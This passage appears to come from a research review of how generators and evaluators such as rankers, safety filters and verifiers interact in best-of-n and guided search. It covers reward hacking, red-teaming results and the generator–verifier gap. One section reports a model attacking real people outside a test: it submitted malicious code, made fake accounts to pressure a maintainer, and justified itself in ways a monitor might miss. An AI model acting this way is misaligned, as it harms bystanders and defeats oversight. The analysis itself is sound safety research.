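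Part of the rise with Beaver may come from prompts that got no answer when the system drew fewer candidates. With ShieldGemma, the system returned nothing for 14% of prompts when it drew one candidate but for only 1.3% when it drew 256, and the additional prompts it answered were presumably harder to answer safely. This can't explain the difference between the rankers, though, because both answered the same prompts.

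The safety labels are a larger source of doubt. Wachi and colleagues count a response as harmful when the filter rated it safe but the HarmBench classifier rated it unsafe. The count therefore includes any false alarms from HarmBench and omits harmful responses that both classifiers missed. The researchers don't treat the labels as ground truth. The comparison between Beaver and Skywork is more reliable than either total because the same labels were used for both, but it would still mislead if one ranker selected more of the responses that HarmBench mislabels. A second judge, GPT-5 mini, which scored safety and usefulness together, also rated the selected responses lower as Beaver chose from larger batches.

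### Capping the ranker's influence

A developer who doesn't know how a ranker's errors are distributed can limit how much the ranker raises any candidate's chance of being chosen. Wachi and colleagues clip all scores to a fixed range, then apply Huang and colleagues' cautious selection rule to the candidates that pass the filter. The rule favours high scores, but it can't make any candidate more than 1 + R/β times as likely to be chosen as it would be at random, where R is the width of the range and β sets how cautious the rule is.

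In the simulated system, R was 4. With β = 1, the unsafe share is capped at five times its starting level of 2.5%, or 12.5%, at any batch size. The observed share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4%. With β = 0.02, the cap is 201 times the starting level, which is too high to limit the unsafe share, and the observed share reached 15.2% with 8,192 candidates.

The cap limits how much the ranker can raise the share of unsafe responses, but it can't remove those the filter has already accepted. If 9% of accepted responses are unsafe, choosing among them at random returns an unsafe one 9% of the time. Lowering that rate takes a better filter, a better generator or a ranker that favours safe responses. Capping such a ranker can make unsafe outputs more common. With Skywork and 256 candidates, the capped rule returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary ranking. As with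 quantilizers, the cap is worth using only when the developer has reason to distrust the highest scores.

### Letting the system return nothing

When every accepted candidate is bad, a ranker can only pick a bad one, and a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons can't detect this. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds a third choice to the comparisons, rejecting both answers. Training on this data gives the reward model's scores a meaningful zero, where a positive score predicts that people would prefer the answer to no answer. The same model can therefore both rank and filter.

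They tested this on the sentiment of film reviews, a matter of quality rather than harm. A very small generator continued the openings of reviews, and a sentiment classifier was used in place of human judges to determine which continuations were positive enough to be acceptable. With one candidate per prompt, the system returned an unacceptable text with a positive reward-model score on 104 of 1,000 prompts. With 32 candidates, that number rose to 210, even though average quality improved. On a hard prompt almost every candidate is unacceptable, so each extra one is another chance for the reward model to overrate an unacceptable text.

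They raise the acceptance threshold as the batch grows, so that the best of n candidates for a hard prompt is as likely to fall below the threshold as a single candidate is to fall below zero. For example, if 90% of answers to hard prompts score below zero, the threshold for 32 candidates is the 99.7th percentile of those scores, because 0.997³² is about 0.9. With these thresholds, two rounds of 16 candidates, and the option to return nothing, false acceptances fell from 210 to 63, with the same generator and reward model. If a developer sets a filter's threshold using single answers, the filter will be too lenient when applied to the best answers from large batches.

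### A perfect verifier for a robot

Researchers working with language models rarely have a perfect evaluator to swap in, but those working with simulated robots can have one, because the simulator can show exactly what each proposed action would do. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a robot controller called π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Several times in each task, the controller proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated each sequence for five steps, scored it for safety and for progress on the task, and averaged the two scores. The robot then carried out the top-scoring sequence.

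Khattar and colleagues kept the controller and the robot's surroundings the same and changed only the simulation inside the verifier. They either added errors of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects or made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. They ran each of 60 task cases ten times under every condition. A run counted as a violation if the robot broke at least one safety constraint, for instance by touching a simulated human hand.

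| Verifier | Candidates | Runs with a violation | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| Perfect | 75 | 4.5% | 49.8% |
| Imperfect, average of three kinds of error | 75 | 9.1% | 47.0% |

The verifiers' errors eliminated about four-fifths of the reduction in violations. Violations were still slightly less common with the imperfect verifiers than with no selection, so having more candidates did not make the robot more dangerous on average. The violation rates for the three kinds of error were 9.8%, 7.8% and 9.5%.

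Even with the perfect verifier, violations occurred in 4.5% of runs. Its simulation was exact, but it simulated only five steps ahead, and its scoring weighed safety against progress. Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways such a system picks an unsafe action. In an accepted unsafe choice, the verifier predicts the violation, but the action's progress score outweighs the penalty. This can happen even when predictions are perfect, because it results from how the developer weighted the two scores. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier predicts no violation, but the action causes one.

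To isolate missed choices, where the verifier predicts no violation for an unsafe action, the researchers took decisions saved from runs with noisy object positions. They discarded every action with a predicted violation and picked the remaining one with the best progress score. The number of unsafe picks rose from 95 with the first five candidates to 161 with all 75. No rule that relies only on the verifier's predictions can screen out these picks, because the verifier predicted no violation for them. Some of the rise may come from harder decisions that were counted only with more candidates. With five candidates, the researchers left out 268 decisions because the verifier predicted a violation for every action, but with 75 they didn't have to leave out any. Missed choices also rose with the two faulty arm simulations, from 17 to 50 in one and from 16 to 42 in the other.

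Khattar and colleagues say they chose the paper's sharpest reversals after seeing the results, and that some of these examples overlap. In a banana-placing task, violations rose from 40% of runs with five candidates to 80% with fifty, but there were only ten runs at each setting. In a group of tasks near a human hand, violations rose from 10% with 30 candidates to 18% with 75. When they repeated the hand tasks with more runs, the rise was similar, from 13% to 20%, but a reversal in another group became weaker. The averages over all 60 cases are better evidence of how much verifier errors matter.

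Attempts to repair the selection rule had mixed results. With well-chosen settings, soft best-of-n reduced violations for every kind of error, for example from 7.8% to 5.2% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, but no single setting was best for all of them. Refitting the weights on safety and progress, using true scores for a sample of decisions, reduced violations for one kind of error and increased them for the other two. When object positions were noisy, the fitted weight on safety was zero, presumably because the predicted violations were too unreliable to help. A developer watching only the average reward could easily overlook that such a system no longer uses its safety score.

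### Changing the generator

None of these experiments changes the generator, but earlier work with much weaker models did. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared four systems under red teaming, in which people try to get harmful outputs. Over 300 paid workers made 38,961 attempts. One system was a plain language model, and another was the same model with 14 example conversations of helpful and harmless behaviour in its prompt. A third drew 16 responses from the prompted model and kept the two that a preference model scored as least harmful, a method that Ganguli and colleagues call rejection sampling. For the fourth, they used the same preference model to train the generator by reinforcement learning.

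The prompt made no clear difference to how often workers reported a successful attack. Adding the ranker to the prompted model, a setup called rejection sampling, lowered that rate and produced the system that was hardest to attack, partly because it tended to give evasive answers. The trained generator became harder to attack as it grew. At the largest size, 52 billion parameters, it matched rejection sampling on an automatic harmlessness score.

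This comparison can't show which component was responsible for the improvement. The preference model that ranked the responses and supplied the training reward also produced the automatic score, so the score would miss any harm that the model failed to detect. Workers' reports avoid this problem, but independent reviewers often disagreed with them and with one another about what counted as a success. The generator and preference model were also always the same size. Ganguli and colleagues point out that they could have paired a small generator with a large preference model, which would have separated the two effects.

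Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, come closer to a clean comparison because they tested two generators, each with and without the same output filter. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text, then retrained it from scratch on the 22% of documents that a classifier rated least toxic. The filter sampled up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first with a very low toxicity score, or the least toxic of the four if none scored that low. The table shows how often at least one of 25 returned texts was toxic for toxic prompts.

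| Generator | No output filter | With output filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the documents | 87% | 31% |
| Trained on the least toxic documents | 41% | 8% |

Each repair reduced toxicity on its own, and the two together reduced it much more. If all prompts were equally risky, these figures would mean that 7.8% of single texts were toxic with neither repair, 1.5% with the filter, 2.1% with the new training data and 0.33% with both. On that assumption, the filter cuts toxicity about fivefold for the old generator and sixfold for the new one. These reductions are close to the odds formula's prediction for a filter whose pass rates don't change with the generator. Real prompts differ in risk, so this is only a rough check.

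The comparison is slightly biased towards retraining the generator, because the classifier that selected the training documents also measured the final toxicity. The output filter used a different classifier, yet on its own it still reduced toxicity more than retraining did. Retraining on the selected documents also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, to about the level of a model a third of its size. The decline was greatest for text by or about marginalised groups.

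Human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen, but they also found that, after the strongest repairs, most of the texts the classifier rated as very likely toxic were false alarms. In the retrained generator's output, 30% of the flagged texts contained the word "gay". As real harm becomes rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of what a classifier flags, so the 8% in the table probably overstates the remaining toxicity. The HarmBench labels in the newer study may have the same weakness, since they cover only responses that had already passed a filter.

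Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built three generators from one language model by prompting it, by training it on good conversations, and by reinforcement learning. They tested each generator with and without a ranker that chose among eight responses. Human participants tried to make each system break a specific rule, such as a ban on threats, and then judged whether it had. Both trained generators broke rules less often than the prompted one. The combination of reinforcement learning and ranking did best, breaking the rule in 8% of conversations. The reward models that ranked the responses had also been used to train that generator, so that result can't show how well the ranker would work with a generator that hadn't learned from it.

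### Keeping both models and changing the search

Changing the search method can also make a system more or less safe, even when both models stay the same. In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B as the generator and a small version of Llama Guard as the scorer against attacks designed to produce harmful text. For about the same amount of computation, roughly half the attacks succeeded against best-of-n, 70% against beam search and 80% against tree search. By contrast, beam search had clearly beaten best-of-n on the mathematics problems described earlier.

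Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how much computation each method needs. Beam search and tree search call the scorer at every step, while best-of-n calls it once per finished response, so it can generate many more responses with the same computation. When they increased the continuations beam search explored at each step from two to four, the share of successful attacks fell from 78% to 56%, but the computation rose more than two and a half times. The test was small, and it doesn't show that beam search would be less safe with unlimited computation.

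### The swaps side by side

The experiments define harm differently, so the figures can be compared only within a row. Only the robot experiment includes an evaluator whose predictions are known to be correct.

| Study | Held fixed | Swapped | How harm changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | Output filter | Generator trained on all documents, then on the least toxic ones | At least one toxic text in 25: 31% to 8% |
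| Welbl and colleagues | Generator trained on all documents | No output filter, then a filter | At least one toxic text in 25: 87% to 31% |
| Glaese and colleagues | Reward models and rules | Prompted generator, then trained ones | Fewer broken rules; 8% of conversations for the best system |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Prompted generator | No ranker, then a ranker choosing among 16 responses | Fewer successful attacks, with more evasive answers |
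| Wachi and colleagues | Candidates and filter | Beaver as ranker, then Skywork | Unsafe responses at n = 256: 13.4% to 6.8% |
| Wachi and colleagues | Candidates and ranker | Llama Guard as filter, then ShieldGemma | Unsafe responses at n = 256: 13.4% to 14.8% |
| Khattar and colleagues | Robot controller and surroundings | Perfect verifier, then imperfect ones | Runs with a violation at n = 75: 4.5% to 9.1% |
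| Qiu and colleagues | Generator, scorer and approximate computation | Best-of-n, then beam search or tree search | Successful attacks: about 50% to 70% or 80% |

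## Whether models judge outputs better than they produce them

Choosing among many candidates helps only if the evaluator can tell good ones from bad. When the evaluator is a language model, developers hope that it recognises a right answer more often than it writes one. Researchers call this difference a generator–verifier gap, but they use the phrase for at least three quantities. Depending on which one is measured, the same failure may be attributed to the proposal distribution or to the evaluator.

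### Three quantities called a gap

Suppose a system uses the same model to write 100 candidate answers for each task and to judge them. A single attempt is right on 50% of tasks, at least one candidate is right on 90%, and the selected candidate is right on 60%. On a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the model labels 75% correctly.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
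| Coverage minus success after selection | 90 − 60 | 30 points |
| Skill at judging minus skill at producing | 75 − 50 | 25 points |
| Gain from filtering a model's outputs by its own judgments | 60 − 50 | 10 points |

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap as coverage minus success. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) mainly compares a model's skill at judging outputs with its skill at producing them. The gain from filtering matters most to researchers who want models to improve by learning from their own best outputs.

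The system in the example fails on 40 of 100 tasks. On 30 of them, the batch contained a right answer but the evaluator picked a wrong one. On the other 10, the generator produced no right answer, so even a perfect ranker would have failed. The evaluator's share of the failures, measured as coverage minus success, is therefore 30 points, and the generator's is the remaining 10.

The 10-point gain doesn't show whether the generator or the evaluator is at fault. It would be the same if the generator covered only 60% of tasks and the evaluator never missed a right answer. The 25-point difference in skill describes only one model, not a system that pairs two. This difference is also easy to misread, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost never produces a correct proof. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a model would get by always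 giving the more common verdict.

A better evaluator reduces coverage minus success and increases the gain from filtering. With a perfect ranker, the first would fall from 30 points to zero and the second would rise from 10 points to 40. A paper that reports closing the gap can therefore be consistent with one that reports a large gap, if they use "gap" for different quantities.

Even the 30 points are not entirely due to the evaluator. Suppose an evaluator accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns an accepted candidate at random. If 50 of the 100 candidates are right, the system returns a right one about 95% of the time. If only one is right, about five wrong answers are also accepted, and the system returns the right one about 20% of the time. Coverage counts both tasks as solved. The evaluator has the same error rates on both, but selection is much harder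 on the second because the generator produced only one right answer.

### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between coverage and success without changing the generator. They had the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct write 100 responses to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general exam questions, then scored the responses with 33 open reward models and model judges. Their method, Weaver, turns each score into a yes-or-no vote, discards the least useful of these verifiers, estimates the accuracy of the rest, and gives more weight to the more accurate ones.

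Weaver needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions, because it infers accuracy mostly from how often the verifiers agree. In a simplified version, half the responses are right and each verifier errs independently, equally often on right and wrong responses. Two verifiers with accuracies a and b then agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose verifiers A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 58%, and B and C 56%. If all three are better than guessing, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C, so we can find their accuracies without marking any responses.

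The method's weak point is its assumption that verifiers make independent errors. If two verifiers tend to accept the same wrong answers, the method treats their agreement as evidence that they are accurate. Iyengar's model judges made many of the same errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that each added verifier helped less, and attributed this partly to shared biases on hard questions.

Weaver still worked well on these four sets. On average, at least one of the 100 responses was right for 91.9% of questions, and the table shows how close each method came to that figure.

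| Method | Average success | Coverage minus success |
|---|---|---|
| One response, no selection | 68.4% | 23.5 points |
| Unweighted average of ten top reward models | 69.1% | 22.8 points |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 19.7 points |
| Highest-scoring single reward model | 72.7% | 19.2 points |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 4.2 points |

Averaging ten leading reward models was worse than using one, so Weaver's gain came from weighting the models, not just from using more of them. With the single reward model, the system failed on 27.3% of questions, mostly because it passed over a right answer. With Weaver and the same generator, it failed on 12.3%, and in two-thirds of those failures none of the 100 responses was right, so the generator was now the main obstacle.

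Calling dozens of verifiers for every response takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, to reproduce Weaver's verdicts. It kept about 98% of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation. Weaver did worse on a harder set of competition problems, where right responses were scarce, as the example with one right answer in a hundred suggests it would.

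### Unit tests and weaker generators

Weaver holds the generator fixed and improves the evaluator. Stroebl and colleagues did the reverse, using the same unit tests to check programs from models of very different ability, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Command families. Each model wrote at least 200 programs for every problem in HumanEval and 50 for every problem in MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks. They again used the published tests as the filter, and larger sets of hidden tests to determine which passing programs were correct.

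Among programs that passed the published tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. The relationship was nearly linear across model families, and most of it came from problems with poor published tests. For example, one problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution turned decimals into whole numbers but still passed, because the published tests contained only whole numbers.

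The odds formula predicts much of this pattern even if the tests accept every model's wrong programs at the same rate. The table illustrates this with invented figures, assuming that the tests accept all correct programs. Weaker models' wrong programs may also pass more easily, as Stroebl and colleagues suggest that these models produce fragile solutions that exploit the tests' limits.

| Generator | Correct programs | Wrong programs that pass | Wrong share of accepted programs |
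|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 10% of them | 19% |
| Strong | 90% | 10% of them | 1.1% |
| Strong, with subtler mistakes | 90% | 30% of them | 3.2% |

The weak generator's accepted programs are wrong 17 times as often as the strong one's, although the tests accept the same fraction of wrong programs from both. In the last row, the tests accept a larger fraction of the strong generator's wrong programs, as Iyengar found for capable models. Even then, the strong generator's accepted programs are wrong much less often, because it writes so few wrong programs.

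Either way, the rate of false acceptances depends on both the generator and the test suite. The share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on how often the generator errs, and the fraction of wrong programs that pass depends on the kinds of errors it makes. A developer who measures a test suite's reliability with one generator therefore can't assume the same figure for another.

This limits the accuracy a weak generator can reach through repeated sampling. In the table, 81% of its accepted programs are correct, and sampling more programs won't raise that figure. The strong generator is correct 90% of the time on a single attempt with no tests. Stroebl and colleagues found real cases in which a weaker model could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs it wrote.

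The ceiling also helps explain why the best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free. If a wrong program does c times as much harm as a correct one does good, returning an accepted program is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c). This threshold is 80% for c = 4 and 89% for c = 8. Accepted programs exceed it on the easy problems, but often not on the harder ones, where a program is accepted only after more attempts. As the number of attempts grew, false acceptances rose much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families than for Llama 3.1 70B, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

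The experiment used short exercises with tests written by people. Most real software would need tests written by models, which can also reject correct programs. The experiment did not cover this problem.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mathematics benchmarks usually compare a solution's final answer with the known one, but a flawed argument sometimes reaches the right answer. For *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, annotators read solutions step by step and marked right answers that rested on skipped steps, bad logic, miscalculation or a misunderstood concept.

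Here too, the same check was more reliable with some generators than with others. On problems from the AIME, a hard American school competition, general-purpose Llama models reached right answers by flawed reasoning more often than Qwen models trained for mathematics. Training mattered more than size, since even the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters did so less often than the Llama model with 70 billion, whose solutions contained more leaps and logical errors. For the largest Qwen model, right answers were also more likely to rest on flawed reasoning when the problems were harder.

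Flawed solutions inflate coverage more than success after selection, because coverage counts a problem as solved if even one answer in the batch is right by luck. When people did the grading, the gap between coverage and best-of-n success was smaller than under automatic grading. In the earlier example, the system had 90% coverage and 60% success. If careful reading lowered coverage to 75% and success to 55%, the evaluator's share of the failures would fall from 30 points to 20, and the generator's would rise from 10 to 25. Lucky answers may also inflate Weaver's coverage, because three of its four question sets are multiple-choice.

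A skipped step should count as a failure for a student or a developer collecting training data, but not for someone who needs only the number. The study is also small and predates current reasoning models. The strongest model that the researchers used to detect flawed solutions was GPT-4o, which did poorly.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean removes this kind of error. Since no invalid proof passes, the odds formula gives zero whatever the generator's error rate. The pairing no longer affects reliability, only the amount of computation needed. A generator that finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and the proof it finds is as sound as one from a far better model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that, with perfect verifiers, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters can match one with 70 billion on two sets of mathematics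 problems. Stroebl and colleagues' ceiling doesn't apply, because it comes entirely from false acceptances.

The formal statement may still not match what its author meant. If someone translating a theorem accidentally writes two contradictory assumptions, a short, useless proof exists, because anything follows from a contradiction. A system that draws enough candidates will probably find that proof. Drawing more candidates then makes a false success more likely, as it does with a bad reward model.

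A mistranslation is easier to contain than a flaw in a reward model, though, because a person can check the formal statement once, before the generator writes anything, and that check covers every candidate. This protection disappears if the generator also writes the statement, because the error rate then depends on the generator again, and a weak one may mistranslate more often. The need for translation is also the main reason proof checkers cover so little, even within mathematics.

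### Facts a model can confirm but not recall

To control what the models had learned, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight small open models on paraphrases of them. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to state the invented facts sooner than the ability to recognise them. With enough training on a fact, the gap between the two abilities usually closed because the models became good at both.

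Updating a model could make it better at producing answers than at judging them. The researchers changed the answers and trained the models only on the new ones. The models then gave the new answer, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. In such a model, only the generator is fully up to date. This would do little harm if the model judged only its own answers, since it has almost stopped producing the old one. It would matter more if the candidates came from an older model or from old documents.

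Larger commercial models showed traces of the same problem. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models whether a song had held a particular place in the American charts in a particular week. The models wrongly said yes more often when the song had held that place a week earlier or later than when it was a random song from the top ten.

On other questions, a model can judge answers better than it produces them, so it could filter out many of its own mistakes. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it filtered its own answers at those rates, about 87% of the accepted ones would be right.

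That figure is probably too optimistic. The researchers made up the wrong scores in the test, whereas a filter would have to catch the model's own mistakes, which the model presumably finds more plausible. As Davidson and colleagues point out, "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

Using another company's model as the evaluator helps less than one might hope. On closing prices for the American stock market, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but they were both wrong more than twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Giving the models more time to reason didn't close the gap either, and it made GPT models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

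### Judging safety research

Unlike factual questions and programming tasks, safety research often has no right answer, and on one test models showed barely any skill at judging it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to score them. The researchers scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident of their scores and rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. They then asked models which proposal in each pair was better.

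The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimated the figure for other human researchers at 77%, taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher who had not taken part in the same discussion. On the 50 pairs where one such researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the top models on general tests of AI agents, but they also scored near chance on *TASTE*. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. The scores do suggest that none of the models would be much use for ranking proposals here, since an evaluator that is right 60% of the time picks the better of two proposals only slightly more often than chance.

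Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but best-of-n compares answers to the same question. On such pairs, Baig and colleagues saw some evidence that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered its question.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few words of reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort might well raise the models' scores. It might also change the human verdicts they are scored against, since agreement among experts doesn't prove that the proposal they prefer would lead to better research.

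*TASTE* also can't establish that models produce proposals better than they judge them, because it doesn't measure how good the proposals are compared with human ones. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) offers an indirect comparison. Models designed a series of experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI development, and a separate coding agent ran them and reported the results. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the computation for experiments. But the models could see results and drop bad ideas, and much of their success may come from that feedback, which a model judging a proposal from its text alone doesn't get.

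### An attack that the model called harmful

None of these studies measures whether a model recognises harm better than it avoids causing it. The closest evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The model attacked people who had nothing to do with the test, submitting malicious code to a real software project and creating fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

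Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment just before the model submitted the code. They took a summary of its work and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue from each version, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

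With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

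In this report's terms, the same weights produced a bad proposal distribution when working on a task and a better verdict when answering a question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not examine the training to check. Given their result, a developer might hope to pause the model before each risky action, ask a fresh copy about the action, and block it if the copy objects.

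The experiment suggests such an evaluator but doesn't test one. The models' answers didn't block any actions, and they depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear difference between what they said and what they did. The answers also depended on the evidence available. Mythos 5 usually condemned the attack only after it received about four extra pieces of information, so a filter built on its answers would probably have let the original attack through.

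The model's own reasoning could also mislead an evaluator. Mythos 5 often argued, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. An evaluator that read this argument might accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that a monitor at Anthropic would probably have missed similar behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning appeared to justify it.

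A real test would use the question to filter the model's actions, then count how many attacks got through and how many legitimate commands were blocked. The second count matters especially in security work, where permitted and forbidden actions can look nearly identical. A filter that blocked both would be safe only because it prevented the model from doing its job.

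## Search in which scores steer generation step by step

In beam search and tree search, the evaluator scores unfinished answers, and those scores determine which ones the generator continues. A wrong score therefore changes which candidates exist later. This makes it harder to tell whether the generator or the evaluator caused a failure than when the evaluator scores only finished answers and can't affect what the generator writes.

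### Step-level beam search

A step is usually a line of reasoning or code. The system draws K first steps from the generator, scores them and keeps the best b. It then draws K/b continuations of each, for K in total, and repeats the scoring and selection until it has b finished answers. With K = 64 and b = 8, the system keeps eight partial answers each round and draws eight continuations of each. Best-of-n is the special case with a single step, as *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) points out.

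Picking the top scores favours steps that the evaluator happened to overrate. If eight steps are equally good and the scoring errors are normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by 1.4 standard deviations on average, and beam search makes such a choice in every round. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes a version of beam search that returns the answer with the highest accumulated score, so an early overestimate keeps counting in a branch's favour. An early underestimate is worse, because beam search never goes back to a branch it has dropped.

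### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of partial answers and can return to earlier ones. On each visit, it starts at the prompt and chooses a step at every fork until it reaches a leaf, where it adds a new step. It estimates the value of the new partial answer, either with a value model or by letting the generator finish the answer and scoring the result. It then updates the average value and visit count of every step along the path.

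At each fork, a common rule called PUCT picks the step with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + v)

Q is the average value the evaluator has given below this step so far, and P is the step's prior, meaning its probability under the generator. N is the total number of visits to the steps at this fork, v is the number of visits to this step, and the constant c sets how much the search explores.

Suppose a generator is writing a script to free disk space. It gives a prior of 1% to checking where the backups are first, which leads to a good script 90% of the time, and a prior of 99% to deleting old files immediately, which leads to a good script 50% of the time. Let c be 1, let an untried step have Q = 0, and let the evaluator be perfect. The search then visits the second option about 2,700 times before it tries the first. If the first option had a prior of 10%, the search would try it after only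 about 40 visits. At the original 1% prior, a search with a budget of 1,000 visits would miss the better start because of the generator's prior, even though every score was correct.

Now suppose both priors are 50%, but the evaluator wrongly gives the careful start 0.2 instead of 0.9. If the evaluator is wrong only about that first step, the search returns to the careful start on the sixth visit, looks one step further and finds a value of 0.9. The careful start's average rises to 0.55, above the other option's 0.5, and the search recovers. If the evaluator also gives 0.2 to every later step, the careful start gets about 13 of the first 100 visits but only about 160 of the first 10,000, so more search reinforces the mistake. Beam search with b = 1 would have dropped the careful start in either case.

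Text has too many possible steps to list, so the system usually samples a few at each fork. A step with a 1% prior appears among eight samples only 8% of the time. If it doesn't appear, the search won't find it, however many times it visits the sampled steps.

### Why the components can't be separated as in best-of-n

With best-of-n, researchers can test a different evaluator on the same candidates. They can't do this for a whole guided search, because an evaluator that keeps different first steps causes the generator to write different second steps. They can still hold the candidates fixed at a single step and check whether the evaluator chose well there, but these single-step results don't establish whether it chose well over the whole search.

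The n-fold bound also fails, because it assumes independent complete draws. Suppose a script that wipes a backup takes three steps, and the generator writes each step 1% of the time given the previous ones, so it writes the whole script once in a million attempts. Beam search that draws eight candidates per step and keeps only one, always a destructive one if any appears, produces the script with probability (1 − 0.99⁸)³, or about 461 in a million. Best-of-8 generates the same amount of text but can raise the probability at most eightfold. Beam search can raise it up to eightfold at every step, which over ten steps allows an increase of more than a billionfold.

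The same multiplication makes guided search useful. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a method that samples each step in proportion to its probability under the generator times its estimated value. If this makes each of the 20 steps in a desired output twice as likely as under the generator, the whole output becomes about a million times as likely. Finding it by sampling complete answers from the generator could take about a million draws, but with exact values for partial answers it takes a few dozen draws of single steps.

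However, small errors in those values can build up. In one of their examples, the generator writes the letters a, b and c equally often, and the aim is random strings without c. The evaluator slightly overrates partial strings ending in a. If it overrates them by 10%, the method writes a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to see over 100 letters, but over 10,000 it amounts to nearly five standard deviations, so the strings are almost never ones the method would have produced with a correct evaluator. The drift is harmless here because none of the strings contains a c, but it wouldn't be if a stood for a slightly risky action.

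Rohatgi and colleagues also show that beam search can fail even when its values are exact. A value is the average final score over the ways the generator might finish. Suppose one first step always leads to a script that scores 0.6, while another leads to a script that scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. Their values are 0.6 and 0.5, so a search that keeps only one step keeps the first. Eight continuations of the second would almost certainly have included a perfect script. The generator proposed the right step and the evaluator scored it correctly, so the search rule caused the failure.

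Their remedy is a random walk that sometimes erases a step. For a broad class of errors, they prove that its accuracy doesn't fall as outputs get longer. It beat simpler methods in their experiments, which included matching brackets and writing test cases for Python programs. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that beam search still lacked a principled theory of how it improves with more computation. The paper analyses a version in which an external reward model scores only complete responses.

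### Guided search against repeated sampling

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested whether guided search finds right answers that repeated sampling misses. They trained two small open models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, as generators on school problems from GSM8K or competition problems from MATH. They built two kinds of verifier from each generator. The outcome verifier estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. They trained it on 50 or 100 sampled solutions per problem, labelled only by the final answer. The process verifier predicts whether each step is correct, and they trained it on a public set of step labels.

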